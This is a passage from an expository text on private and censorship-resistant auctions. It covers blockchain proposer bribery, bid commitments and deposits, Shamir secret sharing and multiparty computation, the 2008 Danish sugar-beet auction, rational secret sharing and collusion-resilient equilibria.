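Garimidi, Neu and Resnick (2025), in *Multiple Concurrent Proposers*, consider two bidders in an auction whose winner pays its own bid. Suppose the token is worth 10 when the first bidder offers 9. The second bidder sees this offer and the latest price before bidding. If the price has risen to 12, it matches the 9 and wins, because ties go to the later bidder. If the price has fallen to 8, it stays out, and the first bidder pays 9 for something worth 8. Since the first bidder wins only when the token is worth less than its bid, it bids nothing, and the second bidder gets the token for free.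 This happens however short the second bidder's time advantage is.

If the second bidder can see the newer price but not the first bid, the auction still works. Under a standard model of price movements, the seller's revenue approaches the token's current price as the time between the two bids shrinks. Bidders can hide the values of their bids with commitments, but other information can still leak. Alpos and colleagues point out that the timing of a bid can reveal its value when prices are moving, that a bidder's identity suggests how much it will pay, and that a bidder who knows nobody else has bid can safely offer very little.

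### A blockchain as the channel

A blockchain stores messages, called transactions, in a list of blocks. It provides the first guarantee, since everyone reads the same list, and much of the fourth, because the players can let bidding close at a numbered block. It is weaker at ensuring that messages arrive in time. On most blockchains, one computer at a time, called the proposer, decides which transactions go into the next block. Usually the only guarantee is that a valid transaction will appear eventually, which may be too late for an auction that closes at a given block.

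Proposers do leave transactions out. *Price of Censorship* (Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that 46% of the blocks made on the Ethereum blockchain after it changed its consensus method in 2022 came from producers who were excluding transactions under US sanctions. Censorship to comply with sanctions mostly causes delay, because a proposer in another country can include the transaction later. But a bidder who pays for censorship only needs the delay to last until the auction closes.

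In the example, A saves 3 if the proposer leaves out B's bid. B could offer a tip that the proposer collects only by including the bid, but B will lose anyway and gains nothing from being included, so A can have the bid removed for almost nothing. With the refunds, B would lose 1.25 by being left out and might tip up to that amount, but A would still save 2.75.

B can also attack A. If A expects to pay 8, it expects to gain 2 and won't tip more than that. With A's bid gone, B would win at 5 and gain 3, so it can afford a larger bribe. C and D have no reason to tip, so B can have their bids dropped too and pay only the bribe for the item.

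*Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (Fox, Pai and Resnick, 2023) analyzes what happens when the bidders anticipate this. It defines a channel's censorship resistance as the minimum cost of keeping a message out, given the message's tip. With one block and one proposer, that cost equals the tip. In the paper's model of a second-price auction, bids are hidden and tips are public. One bidder, known to everyone in advance, may bribe the proposer, who takes whichever offer pays more. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

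With one honest bidder, the equilibrium is for that bidder to tip half its value and for the briber to pay the same amount to remove the bid whenever the briber's value is at least as high as the tip. The briber then wins three-quarters of the time instead of half. The honest bidder's expected gain falls from 1/6 to 1/12. The seller's revenue falls from 1/3 to zero because only one bid counts, while the proposer collects 1/4 on average. Hiding the bids does not help because the tips reveal them, so a tip of 0.3 must come from a bidder with a value of 0.6.

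The briber's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of bidders grows. Each tip protects every honest bidder by making it more expensive to buy out the whole auction, but only the eventual winner benefits, so each bidder leaves the tipping to the others. With three honest bidders, the equilibrium formula gives the briber about a 92% chance of winning, against 25% in a fair auction.

Running the auction over several blocks, each with its own proposer, forces the briber to pay several times. However, Fox and colleagues find that honest bidders do not tip more as long as there are fewer blocks than bidders, and that their total tips shrink as the number of honest bidders grows. The auction therefore needs more blocks than bidders. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so an auction with a hundred bidders would take over 20 minutes.

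### Several proposers at once

The better solution in the same paper is to have several proposers build blocks at the same time and count any bid that appears in at least one block. Each bidder offers a large tip, which it pays if only one proposer includes its bid, and a small tip, which it pays if more than one does.

Suppose there are two proposers, and B offers each of them 10 for being the only one to include its bid and 0.01 if both include it. If A bribes both proposers to drop the bid, each could earn 10 by including it anyway, so A has to pay each of them 10. Spending 20 to save 3 isn't worthwhile, so A doesn't try. Both proposers include the bid, and B pays almost nothing. Two proposers are therefore enough for the auction to have the same equilibrium outcome as an ordinary second-price auction.

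The small tip must be above zero, because otherwise there are also equilibria in which one proposer includes the bid alone and collects the large tip. The proposers must also act independently, since two who collude are in effect one. B also risks paying 10 for a losing bid if one of the proposers crashes. In the model, B offers the large tip without knowing whether its bid will lose, but a bidder who expects to lose has no reason to take that risk.

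Saraf and colleagues add limited block space and the part of each fee that Ethereum destroys instead of giving to the proposer. They measure protection as the briber's expected cost divided by what the sender expects to pay. At the fee levels of early 2026, this ratio is about 0.09 with one proposer and about 2.5 with 49, and grows in proportion to the number of proposers. Having more than one proposer wastes space because some include the same transaction, but adding further proposers wastes little more.

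A ratio of 2.5 may not protect B. If B pays 1 for inclusion, A can remove the bid for about 2.5 and still save 3. The cost of censorship depends on the fee, while the incentive to censor depends on the item's value. The estimate also assumes that the briber pays every proposer who omits the transaction, even if others include it. Bribes that depend on success are generally cheaper. The model treats tips as fixed, so it does not show how bidders would respond.

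Garimidi and colleagues rely on computers being honest rather than on bribery being expensive. Their protocol runs in each slot, the period in which the network produces one block.

1. Each proposer encodes its batch of transactions as fragments and sends a different fragment to each of a group of computers called relays. Any two fifths of the fragments are enough to rebuild the batch, and one fifth reveal nothing about it.
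2. Each relay signs a list of the batches for which it holds a fragment, and sends the list to a leader.
3. The leader puts the lists into a block, which is valid only if it contains lists from at least four fifths of the relays. A batch counts if at least three fifths of the relays have listed it.
4. Once the network has agreed on the block, the relays release their fragments and everyone rebuilds the batches.

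Fewer than a fifth of the relays are faulty, so any valid block contains lists from at least three fifths of the relays that are honest. Every honest relay lists every batch that an honest proposer sent on time. The leader therefore cannot drop only B's bid. To keep B's bid out, it must fail to produce a valid block, which keeps A's bid out of that slot too. If the lists contain conflicting versions of a proposer's batch, everyone discards it, so a proposer cannot equivocate either.

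This adds one round trip to the time the network needs to agree. The guarantee holds only while messages arrive within the limit Δ and fewer than a fifth of the computers are faulty. B must also submit its bid through an honest proposer, who can read it. Earlier systems with several proposers were mostly built for speed, and many let one computer delay batches of its choice until the next round.

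Newer designs differ in when their protection applies. According to *Cadence* (2026), a system called Prefix Consensus may leave up to f slots unprotected even after the network has become reliable, where f is the number of faulty computers. An auction might close in one of those slots. In Chorus, the protocol that *Cadence* proposes, only slots within a limited period after the network becomes reliable may be unprotected. In Constellation, built for the blockchain Solana, a group of computers attests to the proposals and so limits what the leader can leave out, as in the protocol of Garimidi and colleagues.

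### When the last block never comes

A guarantee that covers each block can fail at the end of the auction. Suppose bidder A's bid is already in the second-last block, and A controls the leader of the last one. Bidder B's bid arrives in time for the last block, but the leader doesn't produce that block, so B's bid is left out. Alpos and colleagues conclude that an auction needs a guarantee that a timely bid will count whether or not any particular block is produced.

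Their protocol separates proving that a bid was on time from getting it into a block. Before the auction closes, B sends a commitment to a committee whose members sign it along with the time. Once enough members have signed, B has a certificate that its bid existed before the deadline. B then reveals the bid to a second committee. Each member lists the bids it has seen, and the auction must take account of every listed bid that has a valid certificate. Only the winning bid goes onto the blockchain, so B pays no fee if it loses and has no reason to stay out of the auction to avoid one.

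The second committee follows a modified form of FOCIL, an Ethereum proposal, still a draft in mid-2026, in which a committee lists transactions that the next block must include. Saraf and colleagues object that strict lists may drive out proposers whose local law forbids including certain transactions, which would concentrate the network in fewer countries. The protocol of Alpos and colleagues needs an honest majority in the first committee but only one honest member in the second. It also needs a network that hides who sent each message, because otherwise the first committee would learn who was bidding.

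## Keeping bids secret and making players finish

Everyone can read a bid sent over a broadcast channel, so players usually bid in two stages. Before the deadline, each player broadcasts a commitment, which fixes its bid without revealing it. After the deadline, each player opens its commitment by broadcasting the bid, and the others check that the two match.

A simple commitment is a hash of the bid together with a long random string. To open it, the player publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without the random string, B could hash every plausible bid and see which result matches A's commitment. The string must also stay secret until the player opens the commitment. Alpos and colleagues hash each bid with a string that a public registry lists, so a bid seems to stay hidden only if the message contains something else rivals can't guess.

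### The bid that nobody opens

Suppose the four players commit to their true values of 10, 8, 5 and 3, and B then never opens its commitment. The others can't read B's bid and have to ignore it, so A wins and pays 5 instead of 8. B gets nothing either way, so A can pay it a small bribe not to open.

A player can also profit by not opening its own bid. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, A could register under three names and commit to bids of 6, 9 and 10. If B opens a bid of 8 first, A opens only the 9. If B's bid had been 5.5, A would have opened only the 6. In effect, A chooses its bid after seeing B's. A also gains by opening none of its bids if the item, such as a traded token, has lost so much value since the players committed that A would rather not win it.

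Alpos and colleagues point out that no auction can keep bids hidden, stop players from withdrawing them freely and also cost nothing to enter. A player who risks nothing can commit to a bid, look at the other bids and stay silent whenever that is profitable. The usual remedy is a deposit that a player forfeits if it doesn't open its bid.

### How large a deposit must be

A saves 3 if B stays silent, so A will pay B up to 3 for its silence. A deposit of more than 3 makes this bargain unprofitable for the pair. A could also pay several players to stay silent.

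| Silent players | A pays | A saves | Deposit per player that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 3 | more than 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 5 | more than 2.5 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 8 | more than 2.67 |

A deposit of just over 3 is therefore enough for these four bids, but nobody knows the bids when it is set. If C and D had bid 0, B's silence would have saved A 8. The saving is the gap between the second- and third-highest bids, so a safe deposit has to be about as large as the highest value any player might have. It also has to be the same for everyone, because a deposit that depended on the bid would reveal it. If the players share the price through Cavallo's refunds, the pair gains only 1.5 from B's silence (A saves 2.75 and B loses 1.25), so any deposit above 1.5 is enough for these bids.

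Destroying a forfeited deposit prevents colluding players from getting part of it back. *MPC-EVM* (2025) describes an auction run by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The contract takes a minimum deposit from every bidder, and if the winner's bid turns out to exceed its deposit, the contract shares that deposit among the other bidders and the auction's beneficiary. Suppose the four players applied this rule when B stayed silent and split B's deposit equally between A, C, D and the seller. A would get a quarter of it, so A and B together would lose only three quarters, and the deposit would have to exceed 4.

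Deposits also make censorship more harmful. If A can keep B's opening message out of the blockchain until the deadline, B loses both its place in the auction and its deposit, and A may receive part of it.

In the protocol of Alpos and colleagues, one deposit covers any number of auctions. To withdraw it, a player must show that in every auction it either revealed its bid or didn't take part. If up to n auctions run at once, a player can leave as many as 3n − 1 bids unopened before the system excludes it: n before anyone may report it as inactive, n during the notice period, and n − 1 in auctions that started before that period ended. The deposit must therefore be at least (3n − 1)u, where u is the intended penalty for each unopened bid. If u is 3, the minimum deposit is 6 with one auction at a time and 87 with ten.

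A player that missed the opening can recover its deposit by showing that its bid was lower than the winning bid. This protects players whose machines crash, and it does no harm when winners pay their own bids. In a Vickrey auction, however, it seems to leave the original problem unsolved. B could withhold its bid of 8 until A has won and pays only 5, then recover its deposit by proving that 8 is less than A's bid of 10.

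A similar penalty can deter an auctioneer from concealing its own bids, as in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025).

### Opening a bid without the bidder

The players can arrange for somebody else to open B's bid instead of punishing B's silence. One method is timed encryption, which turns the bid into a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. Riggs, a system that Alpos and colleagues compare with their own, uses this method. If B stays silent, anyone willing to do the computing can reveal B's bid of 8. The method fails if one player has a much faster computer than the others expected, because that player can read bids before the deadline.

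Another method is to encrypt the bids with a public key and divide the matching secret key among a committee, so that any t members can decrypt together. Alpos and colleagues object that t members who collude early can read every bid. In their own design, a corrupt majority of the committee can keep a bid out of the auction but can't read it.

A third approach uses secure hardware. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction run by a program inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. The program gives each bidder a separate address on a public blockchain, and B bids 8 by paying 8 into its address. After the deadline, the enclave checks the balances, picks the highest and signs the transactions that settle the auction. B never has to open its bid,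 so it can't refuse to. But an attacker who breaks into a single enclave gets the keys to these addresses and may be able to steal everyone's money.

| Remedy | If B stays silent | What the players assume |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | B loses money, but the price still falls to 5 | The deposit exceeds any gain from silence, and nobody can block B's message |
| Timed encryption | Anyone can compute B's bid | Nobody can compute it before the deadline |
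| Shared decryption key | The committee decrypts B's bid | Fewer than t members collude, and at least t respond |
| Secure hardware | The enclave already has B's bid | Nobody breaks into the enclave |

With all four remedies, everyone can eventually see the losing bids. To keep them secret permanently, the players have to find the winner and the price without opening the bids.

### Splitting a bid into shares

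Suppose B wants three servers to hold its bid of 8 without any one of them being able to read it. B picks a straight line that has the value 8 at x = 0 and a random slope, say 8 + 3x. It sends the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 14 and 17, to servers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. These numbers are shares of the bid, and any two servers can combine theirs to recover it. For example, the line rises by 3 between server 1's share of 11 and server 2's share of 14, so its value at x = 0 is 11 − 3 = 8.

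A single server learns nothing about the bid, because a line through its point can have any value at x = 0. This is exactly true only if the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. With ordinary numbers and positive slopes, a share of 11 would show that the bid is below 11. The method is Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. If B uses a polynomial of degree m − 1 instead of a line, any m shares recover the secret and fewer reveal nothing.

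The servers can also calculate with numbers that none of them can read. They do this with secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output.

Suppose A shares its bid of 10 using the line 10 + 2x, which gives the three servers shares of 12, 14 and 16, and B shares its bid of 8 using the line 8 + 3x, which gives them 11, 14 and 17. To add the bids, each server adds its two shares. The results are 23, 28 and 33, which lie on the line 18 + 5x, so the servers now hold shares of the total, 18, without having exchanged a message.

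Multiplying takes more work. If each server multiplies its two shares, the results are 132, 196 and 272. These lie on the curve 80 + 46x + 6x², so the servers need all three to recover the product, 3 × 132 − 3 × 196 + 272 = 80. To get back to a straight line, each server splits its result into three new shares and sends one to each server. Each server then combines the shares it holds using the same weights, 3, −3 and 1. The results are ordinary shares of 80, and any two are enough to recover it.

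### Finding the winner and the price

The servers need to learn only whether A's bid or B's is higher. If they subtracted their shares and opened the result, they would also reveal that the bids differ by 2. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues solve this with binary digits in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*.

1. If all bids are below 16, the servers add 16 to the difference and get shares of 18. The result is 16 or more exactly when A's bid is at least as high as B's. The servers therefore need only the binary digit that stands for 16, which is 1 in 18 (10010). If the bids were the other way round, the result would be 14 (01110) and the digit would be 0.
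2. The servers jointly create a random number, say 45, and hold shares of each of its binary digits, so none of them knows the number.
3. They open 64 + 18 − 45 = 37. This reveals practically nothing about the 18, provided that the random number comes from a much larger range than the bids.
4. Still using shares, they add the 45 back to the 37. The sum is 82, or 64 + 18, so its digit for 16 is the one they want. Both 37 and 45 have a 0 in that place, but their last four digits, 0101 and 1101, add up to 18, which carries a 1 into it.

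The servers can keep the digit in shared form, as c, instead of opening it. The higher bid is then 8 + c × (10 − 8), and subtracting this from the sum of the two bids gives the lower one. The servers can go through all four bids this way, keeping shares of the highest bid so far, the second-highest, and the leading player's number. At the end they open only the player's number and the second-highest bid, and announce that A wins and pays 8. Nobody learns that A would have paid 10 or that D bid 3, whereas everyone would have learned both on the platform of Apt and colleagues. C can tell that either B or D bid 8, but not which.

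The output can still reveal more than the players expect. If they publish Cavallo's refunds, which are 1.25 for A and B and 2 for C and D, anyone can work out that B was the runner-up and that the third-highest bid was 4 × 1.25 = 5.

The servers also can't check that a bid is a player's true value, so the auction still needs the second-price rule.

### From two servers to none

Some of the first private auctions used two parties instead of three. In 1999, Naor, Pinkas and Sumner's *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design* added an auction issuer, which writes the program that computes the result but takes no active part in the auction. The issuer scrambles the program so the auctioneer who runs it sees only random-looking keys instead of the bids' digits. Neither party learns the losing bids unless the two collude.

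*Fully private auctions in a constant number of rounds* (Felix Brandt, 2003) removes the servers and has the bidders compute the result themselves. The protocol covers sales of several identical items in which every winner pays the highest losing bid, and anyone can check that the bidders followed it. It can also reveal the price only to the seller and the winners. The bidders encrypt their bids with a key that they all hold jointly, so even three colluding bidders can't read the fourth one's bid. For the same reason, a single bidder can stop the auction by refusing to help decrypt the result.

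*Brandt's Fully Private Auction Protocol Revisited* (2012) found a weakness in the proofs bidders supply to show they are following the rules. With some versions of these proofs, dishonest bidders can manipulate the published data so that the seller can work out everyone's bids.

Encryption also assumes that certain calculations are too hard for an attacker. In *On the existence of unconditionally privacy-preserving auction protocols*, Brandt and Sandholm (2008) asked what bidders could achieve without this assumption and without trusting anyone, including some fraction of the other bidders. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid can be fully private. The price starts high and falls step by step, and at each step the bidders say in turn whether they accept. With the four players, A accepts at 10, and the others reveal only that they hadn't accepted by then. The number of steps grows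 with the number of possible prices, so an auction with 32-digit binary prices can take over four billion steps. Brandt and Sandholm prove that no fully private protocol is more efficient.

They also prove that a second-price auction can't be fully private in this sense with more than two bidders. An auction with a rising price shows the difficulty. With only A and B, the auction ends when B drops out at 8, which reveals only the price. With all four bidders, everyone also sees D drop out at 3 and C at 5. A private Vickrey auction with more than two bidders therefore has to rely on computational hardness, trusted hardware, or a limit on how many participants collude.

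A similar trade-off exists even when an auctioneer runs the sale. Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, consider auctions in which the auctioneer communicates with each bidder separately and no one randomizes. In the least revealing of these, the bidders can learn less only if the auctioneer learns more. The sealed first-price, rising-price and falling-price auctions are all among the least revealing. The sealed second-price auction is not, because the auctioneer learns that A values the item at 10, although it needs to know only that A would pay more than 8.

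### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Bogetoft and colleagues ran what they believe was the first large practical application of secure multiparty computation on 14 January 2008. Danish farmers held contracts to supply sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only processor. The European Union had cut its support for the crop, and the farmers needed to trade contracts so that production could move to where it paid best. The farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because it could use the information when it renegotiated the contracts. Danisco wouldn't accept an auction run without its involvement, since some contracts were security for the farmers' debts to it, and hiring a consultancy would have been expensive.

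Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system therefore acted jointly as the auctioneer. Each ran one server and held one share of every number, using straight lines like those above. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up their shares to get total demand and total supply at each price, then searched for the price at which the two were closest. They compared the two at the middle price, discarded half of the prices and repeated this, which took about 12 comparisons. The servers could safely reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knows the final price can deduce it.

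The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred the rights to produce about 25,000 tons of beet. The bids contained about 9 million numbers. With that many, decrypting the shares takes longer than searching for the price. A Vickrey auction would differ, because its number of comparisons grows with the number of bidders.

The security of the system depended on the three parties following the protocol, and any two of them could have combined their shares to read every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues thought this was acceptable because none of the three seriously suspected the others of an attack, and none wanted the responsibility of storing the bids. In a survey, about 80% of the farmers who replied said that keeping their bids confidential was important to them.

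### Private auctions on blockchains

A blockchain makes private computation more expensive because every computer in the network repeats what a smart contract does. According to *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025), most earlier private auctions would cost each participant more as the number of bidders grows. Newer systems therefore do most of the work outside the blockchain. In *MPC-EVM*, for example, the contract collects the deposits and requests the computation, while a separate group of computers holds shares of the bids and returns only the winner and the highest bid.

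Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Zama used it to sell its own token on Ethereum between 21 and 24 January 2026. According to Zama's *$118M Committed for the First Encrypted ICO on Ethereum* (2026), each bidder chose a price publicly and encrypted the amount they wanted, and the system calculated the clearing price from the encrypted amounts. Zama reported 118.5 million dollars in commitments. The Defiant's *Zama’s Encrypted Ethereum Token Auction Draws $118M in Commitments* reports 11,103 bidders, including those who used two outside platforms, and a final price of 5 cents. Because the bid prices were public, anyone could see how many people were bidding at each price.

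Somebody must still hold the key that decrypts the result. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) splits the key among up to 512 people, any 16 of whom can decrypt the result without being online at the same time. In a test with four bidders, the system took 0.5 seconds to find the winner and the price from the encrypted bids, and another 1.1 seconds to decrypt that result. Almost all of the 1.1 seconds went on preparation that doesn't use the secret key, so anyone can do it. Each key holder's own part took 4 milliseconds.

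The test allowed only four possible bid values, so it couldn't have handled bids of 10, 8 and 5. Cini and colleagues also assume that a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, and they leave replacing the dealer to future work. Any 16 colluding key holders could decrypt the losing bids as well as the result, without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

### Withholding the last share

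At the end of a multiparty computation, the participants hold shares of the result and must combine them to read it. If the four players compute their own auction and need all four shares, the last to send already has the other three and can read the result before deciding whether to send its own. If B is last and sees that A has won at 8, it can withhold its share and block the sale, and in a plain Vickrey auction it loses nothing by doing so. The players could require only three shares, so that one player withholding its share can't block the result, but then any three of them could read the fourth player's bid.

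Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, study players who most of all want to learn the result and would also prefer that few others learn it. Suppose three players, A, B and C, need all three shares to learn the result and send them simultaneously. If B and C both send theirs, A learns the result whether or not it sends its own, and withholding it keeps the others from learning the result. If either of them withholds, A learns nothing either way. Withholding is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better. The same is true for B and C, so nobody sends a share.

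Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the protocol must end. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague prove this for secret sharing and for every multiparty computation whose result depends on the inputs. All the standard protocols have a known maximum length.

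Their solution makes the end unpredictable. In a simple version with three players, each tosses a coin, sends its share if the coin lands heads, and then must reveal the coin. If somebody cheats, the others stop for good. If nobody cheats but the players still lack the result, they get new shares and try again. A player who withholds its share after tossing heads learns the result alone only if both of the others also tossed heads, which has probability 1/4. Otherwise the others catch it, and nobody learns the result. Suppose the result is worth 10 to a player who learns it alone, 6 if everyone learns it and 0 if nobody does. Cheating is then worth 10/4 = 2.5 on average, compared with 6 for honesty.

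This version fails if exactly two coins land heads, because the player who tossed tails receives two shares, adds its own and has no reason to continue. In the full protocol, the players therefore first work out whether the number of heads is odd, without showing their coins. If it is, the players who tossed heads send their shares, so either all three send or only one does.

A player who has tossed heads and knows that the number of heads is odd will find that the other two also tossed heads with probability

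α² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

where α is the chance of heads. With fair coins this is 1/2, so cheating is worth 5, which is still less than 6. If learning the result alone were worth 30, the probability would have to be below 1/5, and α below 1/3. The protocol takes 5/α³ steps on average, which is 40 with fair coins and 320 if α is 1/4.

Halpern and Teague's protocol needs at least three players. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, found one that also works for two, and extended it to players who cheat together. In each round, the players receive shares that encode the real result with probability α and otherwise encode 0. They can't tell which until they combine the shares, so a player who withholds its share will probably learn nothing and end the game. Honesty is best if

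α ≤ (u(all) − u(none)) / (u(best) − u(none))

where u(all) and u(none) are a player's utility if everyone or nobody learns the result, and u(best) is the most it could get. With values of 6, 0 and 30, α can be as high as 1/5, and the protocol takes about five rounds on average. The designer must know roughly what the result is worth to the players. Both protocols also assume that messages arrive within a fixed time, since otherwise a player could wait to see the others' shares before sending its own.

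These preferences don't fit every auction. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) notes that the problem arises when knowing the result is valuable because others don't know it. A bidder might want to be the only one to know the clearing price of a token it can trade elsewhere, but in the running example, A wants everyone to know it has won.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that some unfairness is unavoidable if players will cheat whatever the consequences. Suppose A and B have bid the same amount and toss a coin over the network to decide who wins. Each commits to 0 or 1, both open their commitments, and A wins if the numbers match. If B opens second, it sees the result first and can quit if it has lost. If A then has to toss a new coin alone, B wins three times out of four.

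More rounds reduce this advantage but never remove it. If one player quits, the other falls back on a result of its own. The fallback results of A and B are unrelated before the first message and the same after the last, so some message must bring them noticeably closer together, and a player can gain by quitting at that point. Cleve showed that in any protocol with r rounds, one of the two players can shift the result by an amount proportional to 1/r. Therefore, unless more than half of the participants are honest, no general protocol can guarantee that either everyone gets the result or nobody does.

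In a tie-break, the players can agree that whoever quits loses. This works because everyone knows which result each player wants. In other computations it may be unclear which result would punish the player who quits, so a deposit is a more general solution.

The deposit must exceed what the player, or anyone paying it, gains when the player withholds its share. If the players cancel the sale for good when B withholds its share, B gains nothing itself, so even a small deposit will make it finish unless somebody pays it to stop the sale. If they rerun the auction without B, A wins at 5, and the deposit must again be more than 3.

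## How many colluding players a protocol can withstand

A deposit can stop A from paying B to leave its bid unopened, but it can't stop A from paying B to bid 0. A then wins and pays C's bid of 5 instead of B's 8, and A and B share the 3 that A saves. B opens its commitment on time and breaks no rule, since an honest player who valued the item at 0 would have done the same. A trusted centre couldn't prevent this either, because it would see only four valid bids.

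Players who do the computing themselves can also collude in ways that a trusted centre rules out. For example, if A and C are the two players who calculate A's price, they can agree to report a price of 0 and share the 8 that A saves.

Assuming that players don't collude over bids makes up for a weakness of the VCG mechanism, and a designer would need this assumption even with a perfectly honest centre. Assuming that they don't collude over the computation replaces a guarantee that the centre used to give. By lowering their bids, A and its partners can at best bring the price down to the highest bid outside their group, whereas falsifying the computation can let them avoid the whole price or choose the winner. No protocol can stop B from bidding 0, but a protocol with enough honest players can make a false computation fail.

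Cavallo's refunds make collusion over bids easier, because the colluders no longer have to pay each other. If C bids 7.9 and B bids 9.9, A still wins, but B's refund rises from 1.25 to 1.98 and C's rises from 2 to 2.48. B only has to be confident that A's value is above 9.9.

### Coalitions and hostile players

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives a game in which everyone gets 0 if everyone plays 0, but two players who both switch to 1 get 1 each and leave the others with −1. Everyone playing 0 is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone gains nothing, but any pair can gain by switching together.

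An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. Let σ be the prescribed strategies of all the players, τ the strategies that a coalition uses instead, and σ′ the prescribed strategies of everyone else. For every such coalition and every τ, at least one member i must find that

uᵢ(τ, σ′) ≤ uᵢ(σ)

In the strong version, no member of the coalition can gain by deviating. Honest bidding in a plain Vickrey auction is k-resilient for every k, because only one player can win and so no coalition can make all its members better off unless money changes hands. It isn't strongly 2-resilient, because A gains 3 when B bids 0 and B loses nothing. Abraham and colleagues used the strong version in 2006 because one player may control the rest of a coalition by hijacking their machines, threatening them or promising them payments.

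Colluding players may also pool their private information and talk to one another while the protocol runs, which can break an equilibrium that they could not break with a fixed plan. For example, suppose one player wins 5 for correctly guessing another's random bit, loses 5 for a wrong guess, and gets 1 for passing. Passing is best until the other player reveals the bit.

Some players may not respond to incentives as the designer expects. Sharing files on the Gnutella network brought a user no obvious benefit and some legal risk. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Other players may want to do harm. An equilibrium is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates this with people at a bargaining table. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in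 a group, so everyone staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't 1-immune, because one person who leaves hurts those who stay.

A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k other players can gain by deviating, whatever t players with unknown aims do, even if they help the coalition. Honest bidding in a Vickrey auction is not t-immune for any t above 0. If D bids 9.9 out of spite, A's gain drops from 2 to 0.1, and even a trusted centre would have to accept the bid. A protocol can therefore guarantee A only that D can do no more damage than it could with a trusted centre.

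### Replacing a mediator with conversation

Game theorists study how to remove the centre using a mediator, a trusted party that collects messages from the players and sends each of them advice. Unlike a trusted centre, a mediator enforces nothing, and the players choose their own moves after receiving the advice. The alternative is cheap talk, in which the players only exchange messages that are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. Cheap talk implements the mediator's equilibrium if it produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every combination of player types.

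*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) works out how many players n are needed for the conversation to be as robust as the original. Its theorems start from an equilibrium that is already (k,t)-robust with the mediator, so they cover collusion over the computation but not over bids. If colluding over bids benefits the colluders even with a mediator, there is no robust equilibrium to carry over.

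The table also gives the largest coalition each bound allows for three small groups. All the bounds assume that messages arrive within a known time and that nobody can intercept a message between two players.

| Players needed | What else the players need | Result | k if n = 4, t = 0 | k if n = 7, t = 0 | k if n = 7, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy and known utilities | Exact | 1 | 3 | 1 |
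| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | Approximate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 3 | 6 | 5 |

In an approximate result, a player may gain up to ε by deviating, and the designer can make ε as small as desired. Results that use cryptography assume that the players can't solve certain hard mathematical problems. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted record of which signing key belongs to which player.

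Shamir's shares show where the first two bounds come from when t is 0. Suppose seven players compute the price using shares, hiding each number on a curve of degree 2 so that two players together can't read it. At the end, everyone announces a share of the price. If A and C announce false shares, the other five shares lie on the true curve. No other curve of degree 2 passes through five of the seven points, because at least three of those five would be true, and three points determine the curve. Everyone can therefore identify and ignore the false shares.

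With five or six players, the others can see that the points don't fit a single curve, but they may not be able to tell whose are false, so they need a threat to deter lying. With four players, A and C can choose false shares that fit a single curve with B's and D's points, and nobody notices.

The threat is a punishment strategy. If everyone outside a coalition of up to k + t players adopts it, every coalition member ends up worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever the coalition does. Cancelling the sale can serve as the threat if the players share the price through Cavallo's refunds, but not in a plain Vickrey auction, where the losers get nothing even if the sale goes ahead.

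A punishment strategy reduces the number of players a protocol needs for each colluding player from three to two, but doesn't reduce the number needed for each hostile player, because a threat deters only players who have something to lose. In their proofs, Abraham and colleagues treat both kinds of player as liars, but assume that only the rational, colluding one fears detection.

The bounds also differ in how long the players must talk. Under the first, a conversation of limited length works whatever the players want. Under the second, the average length is fixed, but the conversation can't have an upper limit. If everyone knew which round was last, the threat of punishment would no longer deter players near the end, as happens when rational players exchange the shares of a secret. With cryptography, with or without a key infrastructure, the conversation gets longer as the stakes rise.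 It also gets longer as ε shrinks, unless there is a punishment strategy.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that, instead of the mediator, players must trust the private lines and, under the last bound, the key infrastructure, but they think people may find these easier to trust. The theorems also do not ensure that A pays.

### Why three players are too few

Abraham and colleagues show that each bound cannot be lowered in general, because with any fewer players there is some game for which no protocol works. A particular game, such as a specific auction, may need fewer players. The case of three players and one potential cheat shows how such a proof works.

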